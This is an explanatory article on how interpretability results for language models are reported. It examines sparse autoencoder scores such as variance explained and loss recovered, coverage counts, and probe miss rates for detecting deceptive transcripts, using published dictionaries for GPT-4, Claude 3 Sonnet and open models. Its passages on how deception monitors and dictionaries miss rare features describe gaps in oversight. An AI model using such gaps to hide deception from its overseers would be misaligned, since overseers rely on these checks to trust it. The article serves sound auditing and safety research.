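# Coverage, reconstruction error and failure rates in interpretability disclosures for AI models

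## What interpretability reports claim and what would make the claims checkable

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. A training process automatically sets the billions of numbers that make up a language model, so its developers can observe what the model does without knowing how it does it. AI developers now cite interpretability findings as evidence that a model is safe, mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's internals. In the executive summary of the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage".

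An outsider can do little with a sentence of that kind on its own. Compare two ways of reporting one finding. The narrative way is: "We looked inside the model and found no sign of deception." A checkable way, with invented numbers, would be:

> We trained a probe (a small classifier) to detect deception from the model's activations at layer 40. We ran it on 50,000 transcripts drawn at random from one million. It flagged 510, and two reviewers who read them all found no deception. We also ran the probe on 200 transcripts in which a test model lied because we had trained it to, and it missed 30.

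This is less comforting but more useful, because a reader can work out roughly what the finding rules out. The probe covered 5% of the transcripts and missed 15% of the known lies. If a share *d* of all transcripts were deceptive, the probe should have caught about 50,000 × 0.85 × *d* = 42,500*d* of them. If that expected number were above 3, the chance of catching none would be less than 5%, so *d* is probably below 3/42,500, or about 7 in 100,000. There could still be about 70 deceptive transcripts in the million. The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise deception when they read it and that the real model's lies resemble the trained ones internally. The second assumption may well be false, but it is stated openly, so readers can challenge it.

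### The basic vocabulary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 260 activations, or about 600,000 numbers.

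Most of those numbers don't stand for just one thing. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. Each feature is a particular mixture of the numbers, and its strength follows one concept. Anthropic's researchers found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that they labelled "sycophantic praise", which responds to phrases such as "a generous and gracious man".

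A sparse dictionary, also called a sparse autoencoder or SAE, is a second network that learns such features without anyone naming them first. Its encoder converts an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to make a copy *ĥ*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the trade-off between them. For a flattering sentence the dictionary might rebuild the activation as a lot of "sycophantic praise", a little of "description of a man", and a remainder that it cannot express.

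With a probe, researchers start from the concept instead. They collect labeled activations, say 1,000 from true statements and 1,000 from false ones, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. One precaution it describes is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy means little.

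To find out what the model does use, researchers can use ablation, which means removing or replacing an internal component and watching how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) illustrates this with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If a researcher copies one component's activation from the Italian prompt into the French one and the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component matters to the difference between the two. The experiment doesn't show which components matter to anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

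A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a given behavior. In the standard small example, a model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. In a two-layer toy model, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) are enough to do this. One head records at each token which token came before it, and the other uses those records to find what followed B last time. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behavior remains.

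### Reconstruction, coverage and failure rates

Interpretability reports contain three kinds of number, and readers can easily mistake a good score on one for a good score on another. Reconstruction figures measure how closely a tool's copy matches the model. Coverage figures measure how much of a stated set of features, prompts or transcripts the researchers analysed. Failure rates measure how often the method is wrong in cases where the right answer is known. They include the miss rate (the share of real cases the method fails to find) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags).

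A dictionary can reproduce nearly all the variance in a model's activations, and be examined in full, while missing most of the model's features. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has exactly 100 features, each with its own perpendicular direction, switching on independently and always at strength 1. Ten are common and switch on for half of all tokens. The other 90 switch on for one token in a thousand. A feature that is on with probability *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, so the common features contribute 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the rare ones together about 0.09. A dictionary that has learned only the ten common features therefore reproduces 2.5/2.59, or 96.5%, of the variance. If its makers read all ten entries, they can truthfully report that they examined 100% of the dictionary. But the dictionary is missing 90 of the 100 features, and if one of those represents "this answer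 is a lie", examining the dictionary will not reveal it.

A probe for that rare feature might detect every lie in the transcripts it is run on, even though its single direction accounts for only about 0.04% of the variance and would be a very poor reconstruction of the model. If the developer runs the probe on one transcript in twenty, 95% of the transcripts go unexamined, however accurate the probe is.

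In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of dictionary on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%. Dictionaries with the same reconstruction figure can therefore differ several-fold in how many features they recover.

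### Why there is usually no answer key

Calculating a failure rate requires cases with a known right answer, and there are hardly any inside a real model. A review by Sharkey and 28 co-authors discusses this difficulty, which arises because developers design the training process, not the mechanisms it produces. For example, researchers who trained a small network on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had no specification to compare it with, and they understood only in retrospect that it used Fourier transforms.

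Human judgment is a poor substitute for testing an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network. In one experiment, annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which set of texts the examples came from. Sharkey and colleagues also complain that researchers in the field have regularly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

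Peer review does not reliably catch claims that are hard to check either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper showed that each explanation was partly right and that the two could not be compared because of the experimental methods used.

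Experiments on the model give only limited help in settling such disputes. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) discusses a case in which researchers patched the direction that seemed to encode a known feature, and the model's behavior changed as expected. They then activated a perpendicular direction and got the same change. Lin and Liu argue that a good score on such a test does not establish that the proposed mechanism is the cause, unless the paper also states the assumptions under which it would. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating these assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but the logical point doesn't depend on the count.

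Because the correct explanation of a real model's internals is usually unknown, researchers test interpretability methods on cases where they know the answer in advance. They can write a toy network's weights by hand, or compile a simple program into weights that implement it exactly. They can also generate artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this and scores how well a dictionary reconstructs the data separately from how many of the underlying features it recovers. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a dictionary's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models. Finally, researchers can train a behavior into a full-sized test model and ask auditors to find it. This method is closest to real use, but it provides a known answer only about the behavior. Auditors can learn whether they were right that the model flatters its users, but not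 which internal mechanism produces the flattery.

All of these share the limitation that a miss rate measured on a constructed case applies only to that case. A developer who quotes it for a commercial model is also claiming that real cases are no harder to detect. Sharkey and colleagues worry that work on toy models encourages methods that fail in more realistic settings. Barez and colleagues go further and leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all. If they don't, miss rates for mechanisms would be much harder to defend, but miss rates for behaviors would still make sense, because people can often determine by other means whether a model lied in a given transcript.

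### What a number needs before anyone can check it

An outsider can test a figure if they know what it counts, out of what total, on which data, and whether somebody else can rerun the measurement.

A coverage figure can depend heavily on the counting rule. Barez and colleagues define one coverage measure as the share of prompts on which intervening on the identified components changes the result by at least some threshold. If the threshold is zero, coverage is 100% for any set of components. Counts of "found" features also depend on how "found" is defined. For example, a dictionary may contain an entry that appears to represent "word beginning with e" but does not activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant entry covers that word. Whoever writes the rule decides whether the first entry counts as found, so they need to publish the rule.

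A report also needs to give the total number of items that could have been examined. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that inspects the 1,000 dictionary features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds nothing alarming and declares the model safer. Korznikov and colleagues used a dictionary of 73,728 entries for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a very small model by current standards. Inspecting 1,000 of those entries would cover 1.4% of the dictionary, which is itself an incomplete copy of the layer. Some totals cannot currently be counted. The survey's example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations comes with the caveat that this share is assumed to be measurable. The survey recommends limiting the claim to what was searched, for instance by reporting that no deception circuit was found among the top 10% of components by estimated importance, rather than claiming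 that no such circuit exists. Transcripts, prompts and dictionary entries make better totals because anyone can count them.

The choice of data matters because the same tool can succeed on one kind of text and fail on another. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat conversations had them. An analyst using the pretraining dictionaries could have wrongly concluded that the model had no internal representation of refusal. Researchers can also pick the examples on which their method looks best, deliberately or not. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete sets of data, reporting the negative cases, and running the method on something meaningless, such as a network with scrambled weights, to confirm that the score drops. That last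 check takes little effort and is informative. On several standard tests, Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with partly random, frozen components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

Rerunning a test is the hardest condition to provide for. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, all of which presuppose that somebody other than the author can do the test. That person needs the tool, the data, the thresholds, and either the model's weights or supervised access to them. Publishing files is enough for an open model like Gemma. The developer of a closed commercial model holds everything, and without opening the model it can at most release the method and test cases for others to try on an open one. Outside reviewers who have only the system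 card can judge only the documentation. Simula, a research institute in Norway, did this kind of review in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which assessed transparency, verifiability and reporting practices and did not set out to evaluate the models directly.

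## Variance explained, and the dictionary that scored 99.96%

Researchers usually judge how well a sparse dictionary copies a model by its variance explained. Over a sample of text, they compare each activation *x* with the dictionary's copy *x̂* and divide the total squared error by the total variance:

FVU = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

variance explained = 1 − FVU

The sums run over all tokens, *x̄* is the average activation, and FVU stands for "fraction of variance unexplained". A perfect copy scores 100%. A dictionary that returned the average activation for every token would score 0%, and a worse one would score below zero.

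A score close to 100% doesn't guarantee a nearly complete copy. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed a third of the variance outside a single direction.

### How one direction can hold nearly all the variance

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first token of a text, have activations far larger than all the others. Early layers produce these massive activations, which are large in only a few of the numbers that make up the activation. They seem to let attention heads place unneeded attention where it does no harm. A head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the text, and when nothing there is relevant, most of it goes to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks.

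Variance is based on squared distances, so a very small share of such tokens can dominate it. Suppose that ordinary activations have a total variance of 100 and that one token in a hundred gets an extra 1,000 along one fixed direction. The extra variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, which is 99% of the new total. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the direction with the most variance (the first principal component, or PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the total.

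Qwen's predictions depend on PC1. Replacing the PC1 component of each activation with its average raised the model's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. But PC1 carries little information about what the text says. Classifiers trained to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion from Qwen's activations averaged 86% accuracy with or without PC1, and 39% from PC1 alone, where guessing would get roughly 35%. The paper calls the variance outside PC1 "content variance".

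### Taking the top direction out of the score

Any error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance splits in the same way. If PC1 holds a share *w*₁ of the variance, then

FVU_total = *w*₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − *w*₁) × FVU_content

where FVU_PC1 is the fraction of PC1's own variance that the copy gets wrong, and FVU_content is the same fraction for everything else. The total is a weighted average, and the weights have nothing to do with which part a reader cares about.

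For Qwen, *w*₁ is 0.99888. The dictionaries copy PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, and FVU_content is 0.32978:

FVU_total ≈ 0.00112 × 0.32978 ≈ 0.00037

The dictionary explains 99.96% of the variance but leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained. The usual figure understates the content error by a factor of about 1/(1 − *w*₁), or 890. A tool that copied only PC1, and copied it exactly, would still score 99.89% on this model, so capturing all of the content rather than none of it raises the score by only 0.11 percentage points.

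Qwen was the extreme case among ten open models, which ranged from GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia to Llama-3.1-70B. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the middle layer of each, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They used the TopK design, which keeps the *k* strongest features for each token (here 64) and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on how strong those features are. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the activation has numbers. For most models they trained five dictionaries with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. These are their results on held-out text for six of the models:

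| Model | Share of variance in PC1 | Variance explained | Content variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 78% |

The Qwen dictionaries rank first on the usual measure of variance explained but last on content variance explained. All the dictionaries left some content variance unexplained, ranging from 12% to 33%. Choosing the best 64 principal components for each token would have left 21–64% unexplained, so the dictionaries did learn something.

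These dictionaries were small and briefly trained, but Delisle and Tan also tested dictionaries that other groups had released. Those in Llama Scope, a set for Llama-3.1-8B, left 32–44% of the content variance unexplained on the same kind of text.

The released dictionaries differ widely in how misleading the usual figure is. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3, the content error was typically 2.1 times the reported error. One dictionary for the smallest model tested explained 87.6% of all variance but 72.6% of content variance. For Llama Scope, the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio was typically only 1.02 to 1.05, though it reached 1.6 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Preprocessing accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI rescales every activation to the same length before encoding it. When Delisle and Tan scored one of its dictionaries in the original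 units, the ratio was 10.9.

So a factor of 890 isn't typical of published dictionaries, and none of these models is a current commercial one. But a reader can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

### The most important features differ from run to run

When a developer reports the features in a dictionary, it matters whether a second training run would have produced the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. Dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their features. EleutherAI, the research group where both work, reported in a blog post that a pair of TopK dictionaries shared about 53%, and found that the overlap shrinks as dictionaries get larger. Paulo and Belrose concluded that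 a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Delisle and Tan found that the most important features recur less often than the rest, contrary to what one would expect. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set the feature to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if some feature in the dictionary from a second run pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, against about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Four other models gave similar results.

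Their explanation starts with how a dictionary reproduces PC1. Suppose PC1 is an arrow of length 1 pointing north. The dictionary could use one feature pointing north, or two features pointing 60° to either side of north, each at strength 1, because their sideways parts cancel and their northward parts add up to 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there are endless sideways directions to choose from, and the TopK objective scores them all equally. Different runs may therefore learn different pairs, and features from two such pairs can have a cosine as low as 0.25. Yet deleting one feature of a pair increases the error a lot, because nothing then cancels the other's sideways part. In this example, the error is as large as if both had been deleted.

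The experiments fit this account well. Features partly aligned with PC1 made up about 1% of each dictionary and almost never recurred, but in the worst-affected models they filled the top of the importance ranking. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature in four of these models, this caused 88–100% of the damage. In the arrows example, the pair needs a total strength of 2 where the single feature needs 1, so a penalty on strength should make the choice less arbitrary. Adding one to the GPT-2 dictionaries raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Dictionaries of the older design, which includes such a penalty, scored 95–100% in all eight models tested. Paulo and Belrose had also found the older design more stable than TopK.

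The effect is weak or absent where PC1 is less dominant. In the two Gemma-2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred, well above the rate for the whole dictionary. In Pythia-1.4B, the effect disappeared at the last layer, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the signal and that unstable ones have little individual effect. I think this is compatible with all of the above, although it seems to contradict it.

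Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and recurrence. The failure is confined to the top hundred or so features, but those are the ones researchers tend to pick when they trace circuits. Gerasimov's group adds that the unstable features lie in regions of activation space that do recur, but that each run divides these regions differently. An auditor who labels one run's feature "flattery" may find no counterpart in the next run, even though both dictionaries cover the same information.

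The number of features that count as shared also depends on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) includes a stricter count, which requires features to pair off one to one and agree in both the encoder and the decoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting both how many matched features point the same way and how many also have the same effect on the output.

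### What removing PC1 fixes

Delisle and Tan propose a correction they call bypass. They subtract the PC1 component from every activation, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the component back to the finished copy. This adds one extra number per token. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Inserting the copies into the model also harmed its predictions by up to 44% less. Loss recovered, another common score, builds on this kind of test.

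For a dictionary that already exists, they suggest excluding features aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. This removes at most 4% of the features from the ranking and makes the top 50 about as reproducible as bypass does, but it doesn't change the reconstruction.

Bypass does much less for the missing content. In Qwen, the unexplained share of content variance fell from 33% to 22%, while variance explained rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. In the other models, the content error shrank by only 1–5% in relative terms. Across whole dictionaries, the share of features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%, so roughly a third to a half still depend on the seed. Classifiers built on 20 bypass features matched the previous accuracy to within a percentage point. Automatically written explanations of the top features predicted their activity better in five models but worse in Llama-3.1-8B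 and Gemma-2-2B.

Even a good content score would be indirect evidence. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures and found that gains on proxy metrics did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

### Two formulas with one name

The formula at the start of this section divides total error by total variance. Another version works out the ratio for each token separately and then averages the ratios. Take two tokens, with the average activation computed from a larger sample:

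| | Squared distance from average | Squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Token B | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Dividing the totals gives 150/10,100, or 1.5% unexplained, so the variance explained is 98.5%. Averaging the ratios for the same copies gives 25.5% unexplained, so the variance explained is 74.5%.

Heimersheim pointed out in his post *PSA* that the widely used library SAELens and the *SAEBench* suite both averaged the ratios. He preferred dividing the totals, but his impression was that people treated the two as alternative definitions rather than thinking one was wrong. That view seems to have changed. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), which used *SAEBench*'s software, lists a "legacy" score, apparently the averaged one, and describes its formula as "previously used,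 incorrect". For one dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it reports 86.7% by the current formula and 73.4% by the legacy one. Delisle and Tan got 79.4% on different text for what is probably the same dictionary.

Averaging the ratios stops a few huge tokens from dominating the score, but it gives a lot of weight to tokens close to the average. A token with a squared distance of 1 from the average and a squared error of 5 counts as 500% unexplained. Averaging also doesn't separate out PC1, which in Qwen dominates even among ordinary tokens. With the massive tokens left out, the dictionaries explained 98.6% of all variance and 72% of content variance.

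Heimersheim initially made this mistake himself when comparing dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M with plain clustering, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a few thousand typical ones. He used one formula for the clusters but took the dictionaries' scores from a site that used the other, so at first only dictionaries with over 100 active features seemed to match clustering. With one formula throughout, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic dictionaries but less than better ones. He also found that the two formulas rank dictionaries within a single layer in much the same way, so the choice of formula matters little as long as every score in the comparison uses the same one.

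### What has to accompany the figure

A developer who reports variance explained should state at least the following:

- The formula, since the choice moved the Gemma score above by 13 points.
- The layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance is 21% at layer 1, 93% at layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation.
- The text, and which tokens they left out. For one dictionary in Qwen Scope, a set released for the Qwen models, Delisle and Tan measured 92.6% on all tokens and 71.6% after dropping the largest 0.8% of them. Passage length matters too, because short passages contain more first tokens. A released Pythia-160M dictionary scored 97.6% on 128-token passages and 88.1% on passages of about 2,000 tokens.
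- The share of variance in PC1. Dividing the unexplained fraction by (1 − *w*₁) then gives an upper limit on the content error. Better still, they can report the content error directly.
- The sparsity, meaning how many features are active per token. Gupte and colleagues retrained a dictionary that scored 88.3%, slightly better than the original's 86.7%, but it used about 4,659 features per token where the original used 82. The activation itself has only 2,304 numbers, so this is hardly a simplification.
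- The number of seeds, and how many features recur. The score alone gives no warning here. Across five GPT-2 runs the content error varied by only about 0.03 of a percentage point, although fewer than half of the features recurred.

For the Qwen dictionaries, all of this fits into a few lines:

> The TopK dictionary has 14,336 features, with 64 active per token, and reconstructs activations from layer 14 of 28, counting from 0. The evaluation used 200,000 tokens of WikiText-103, including first tokens but not padding. The unexplained share of variance is total squared error divided by total variance. The dictionary explains 99.96% of all variance, but PC1 alone holds 99.89% of it. The dictionary explains 67% of content variance (mean of three seeds). About 48% of its features recur in another run.

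## Loss recovered and missing features in dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Variance explained weights errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, but a model's predictions can depend far more on some directions than on others. Researchers therefore also test a dictionary inside the model. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

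They measure prediction quality by the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%. Loss recovered places the damaged model on a scale between some baseline and the intact model:

loss recovered = (*L*_baseline − *L*_dictionary) / (*L*_baseline − *L*_original)

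In the standard version, which *SAEBench* uses, the baseline is the loss after setting every activation at that layer to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a dictionary that outputs only zeros scores 0%.

### A baseline that almost anything can beat

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 when the dictionary's copies replace the activations and to 11.0 when the activations are set to zero. The loss recovered is (11.0 − 3.2)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 97.5%. If the comparison were instead with a milder replacement that gives a loss of 5.0, the same dictionary, with the same 0.2 increase in loss, would score (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 90%.

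Zero is a generous baseline because researchers usually insert dictionaries in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a language model adds its results. Later layers get little other input, so setting the total to zero for every token deletes what the earlier layers have computed, including which words are in the text. A loss of 11.0 is about what a model would get by guessing at random among 60,000 tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that even a dictionary that explains the model's behavior very poorly can score well against this baseline.

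Some people leave out the baseline. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a personal research log about small models, uses one minus the relative rise in loss, which gives 93.3% in the example above. Its author warns readers not to compare this measure with the standard score.

The log also includes a case where the dictionary that explained more variance raised the loss more. With only eight features active per token, a dictionary for the middle layer of Pythia-410M explained 96.1% of the variance, but inserting it raised the model's loss by 76.5%. A dictionary for the smaller Pythia-70M explained only 80.7% of the variance but raised the loss by 66%. This happens because a small error δ changes the loss by roughly *g*·δ, where *g* measures how sensitive the loss is to each direction, and the most sensitive directions need not be the ones with the most variance.

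The comparison between the two models is uncertain because the error margins overlap and the dictionaries were trained on only ten million tokens. Five times as much training halved the damage to Pythia-70M, and in a check with 32 active features and ten times the training, the larger model did better. Even so, a dictionary can explain 96% of the variance and still badly degrade the model's predictions.

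### OpenAI's 10% of GPT-4

In spring 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures for dictionaries of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, respectively. Both models are long out of date, but the papers show what a developer can disclose about a closed model.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text. They inserted it five-sixths of the way through the model. In a footnote, they reported that its loss recovered was 98.2% against the zero baseline. In the main text, they reported that training a language model from scratch to the same loss as GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted would take about 10% of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

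To convert a loss into computation, developers train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve of loss against training compute, and read off the compute that goes with a given loss. These curves are quite flat, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A model with a loss of 3.2 would then have needed (3.2/3.0)^−20, or 28%, of the compute of a model with a loss of 3.0. For the invented dictionary above, that makes four possible headlines:

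| How to score a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zero baseline (11.0) | 97.5% |
| One minus the relative rise in loss | 93.3% |
| Loss recovered, milder baseline (5.0) | 90% |
| Equivalent training compute | 28% |

The compute figure is far more informative than the 98.2% because it shows that the copy lost about as much predictive ability as GPT-4 gained from its last tenfold increase in training compute. A safety argument that rests on the dictionary leaves out that lost ability. The dictionary also replaced only one layer, and Gao and colleagues tested it on passages of just 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

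Outsiders could not verify the 10% because they did not have GPT-4's weights. They could browse examples of the GPT-4 features in an online viewer and rerun the method on GPT-2, for which OpenAI released code and a full set of dictionaries. OpenAI acknowledged in a public summary, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that many features had no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check interpretations. It thought a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

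### Anthropic's London boroughs

Two weeks earlier, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) had described three dictionaries for the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 features active per token. Because 65% is a minimum for all three, a reader can't tell how much the largest improved on the smallest. A reader also can't tell how much of the 65% was content variance.

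Templeton and colleagues also counted dead features, entries that never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. These made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, so the largest, the "34 million" dictionary, had only about 12 million working entries. Gao and colleagues changed the training to prevent dead features and reported 7% for GPT-4. In a sample of ten million tokens, a valid feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead.

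Their most useful figure for anyone wondering what a dictionary lacks is a simple count. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so it must have represented the boroughs somehow. The researchers looked for matching features in three steps:

1. They gave the model a phrase that ended in the name of the concept and took the five features that were strongest on the last token.
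2. They had Claude write an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it.
3. A person read the explanations and judged whether any of them singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for about 60% of London's 32 boroughs, so about 13 boroughs had no feature.

This works because the model's answers show that it knows about Croydon, though not how it represents the borough. The count of features therefore has a denominator that anyone can look up. The same method would work for any list of things that a model demonstrably knows, but it can't measure coverage of concepts that nobody has listed.

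The counting rule can both overcount and undercount. A feature explained as mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman would not have counted as a Feynman feature, but one whose explanation said "especially Richard Feynman" would have, just barely. The count would also have missed a matching feature in sixth place. A concept without its own feature may still be in the copy as a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

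The count could also be too high, because an explanation such as "Croydon" may fit only a feature's strongest examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted in response to the paper, argues that most of the text that activates its most famous feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments.

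### Rare concepts need enormous dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues then examined which concepts get a feature. They took 100–200 single-word names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features.

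For the largest dictionary, that means a concept needed to appear about once in every 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features, about 80 times as many as the largest one had, and proportionally more training text. The researchers warn that it's unclear whether the dictionary's training data or the model's matters, since the two were very similar. Their search was also crude and would count every ordinary use of "lead" as a mention of the element.

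Because of this rule, someone reading through a dictionary could miss rare and dangerous concepts. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained, but thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all, even in the single layer they studied. They did find features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned that a model can have a feature for lying without being prone to lie, since its training data includes many stories about liars.

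As with GPT-4, outsiders couldn't redo the measurements. Anthropic kept the model's size secret and left the units off some of its graphs. But the paper described the borough procedure clearly enough for anyone to apply it to an open model, which isn't true of the methods behind most claims about coverage.

### What later dictionaries come with

OpenAI later trained a dictionary on GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists its settings in an appendix. The researchers trained it on the base model, using 136 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, and then applied it to chat conversations with fine-tuned versions of that model. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries had no chat transcripts in their training text either. A reconstruction score on pretraining text doesn't measure how well such dictionaries reconstruct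 the model that customers use, so the developer would have to measure the score again on chats with the finished model.

Academic papers now tend to report more. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report variance explained, loss recovered, dead features, agreement between training runs and a practical test. The encoder uses one direction to detect each dictionary feature, and the decoder uses another to write it back. In ordinary training, these two directions can end up nearly perpendicular. Brzozowski and Chung fixed their inner product at 1, which cut dead features from about 20% to nearly none in small dictionaries.

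The results of the practical test were less clear-cut. It checks whether deleting a few gender features repairs a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The new method helped throughout on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B the old method was slightly better in dictionaries with up to about 110 active features. Brzozowski and Chung still calculate loss recovered against the zero baseline, and both of their models are far smaller than a commercial one.

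### What is in the part that dictionaries miss

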